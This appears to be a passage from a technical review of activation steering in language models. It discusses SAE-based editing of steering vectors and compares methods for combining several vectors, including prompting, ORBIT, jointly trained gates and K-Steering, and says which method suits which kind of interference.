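In a separate test, Hiramatsu and colleagues removed a part of the steering vector that worked against its purpose. This strengthened the vector's effect in three of four settings, mainly at the earlier layers. Because the parts are not orthogonal, removing one also partly removes any others that overlap with it. They add that how the vector splits into parts depends on the SAE's starting weights, size and training data. They edited only one vector at a time, so they did not test whether vectors cleaned this way combine better.

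### Matching the remedy to the failure

The table compares what the main methods require. Its last column repeats the average scores for pairs of a language and a behaviour, which come from the only test here that includes prompting.

| Method | Training | Adding an attribute | Most attributes tested together | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | None | Write another instruction | 3 | 72.4 |
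| Setting levels with orthogonalisation | None, but each vector needs a sweep of strengths | Make a vector and recompute a small matrix | 3 | Not tested |
| ORBIT | None, but each combination needs a boost strength | Make a vector and recompute the joint space | 5 | 48.2 |
| Jointly trained gates | Gates for each combination | Train a gate, then retrain the combination | 3 | 82.5 |
| MAT-Steer | Vectors and gates | Retrain | 3 | Not scored |
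| K-Steering | One network for all attributes | Retrain the network | 5 | 43.2 |

Solving for the strengths, setting levels, ORBIT and editing all deal mainly with geometric overlap. If two vectors at the same layer have a high cosine similarity and the replies are over-steered, solving for the strengths is the natural first step because it takes almost no computation. It can also remove a known side effect that several vectors share. If one vector causes the unwanted effect on its own, it makes more sense to edit that vector or rebuild it from better prompt pairs.

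Setting levels suits vectors that overshoot on some prompts and fall short on others, because the push then depends on where the activation starts. ORBIT is worth trying when long vectors dominate the rest of the activation, especially for personality traits, where its results are best. It seems poorly suited to changing the output language. In the nine-model test, it beat prompting when the target was English but scored only 22.4 for Arabic, perhaps because the activations contained little Arabic to redirect.

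Only the trained methods can account for interactions between vectors in later layers. The German and brevity vectors may be nearly orthogonal and each work alone, yet adding the brevity vector may still weaken the German when adding a random vector of the same length does not. In that case, correcting the geometry won't help much. Joint gates have the best evidence there, provided the combination is fixed and there are example replies to train on. A product that lets users combine any two of 20 attributes would have 190 possible pairs, and training gates for all of them would be hard to justify if a written instruction works nearly as well.
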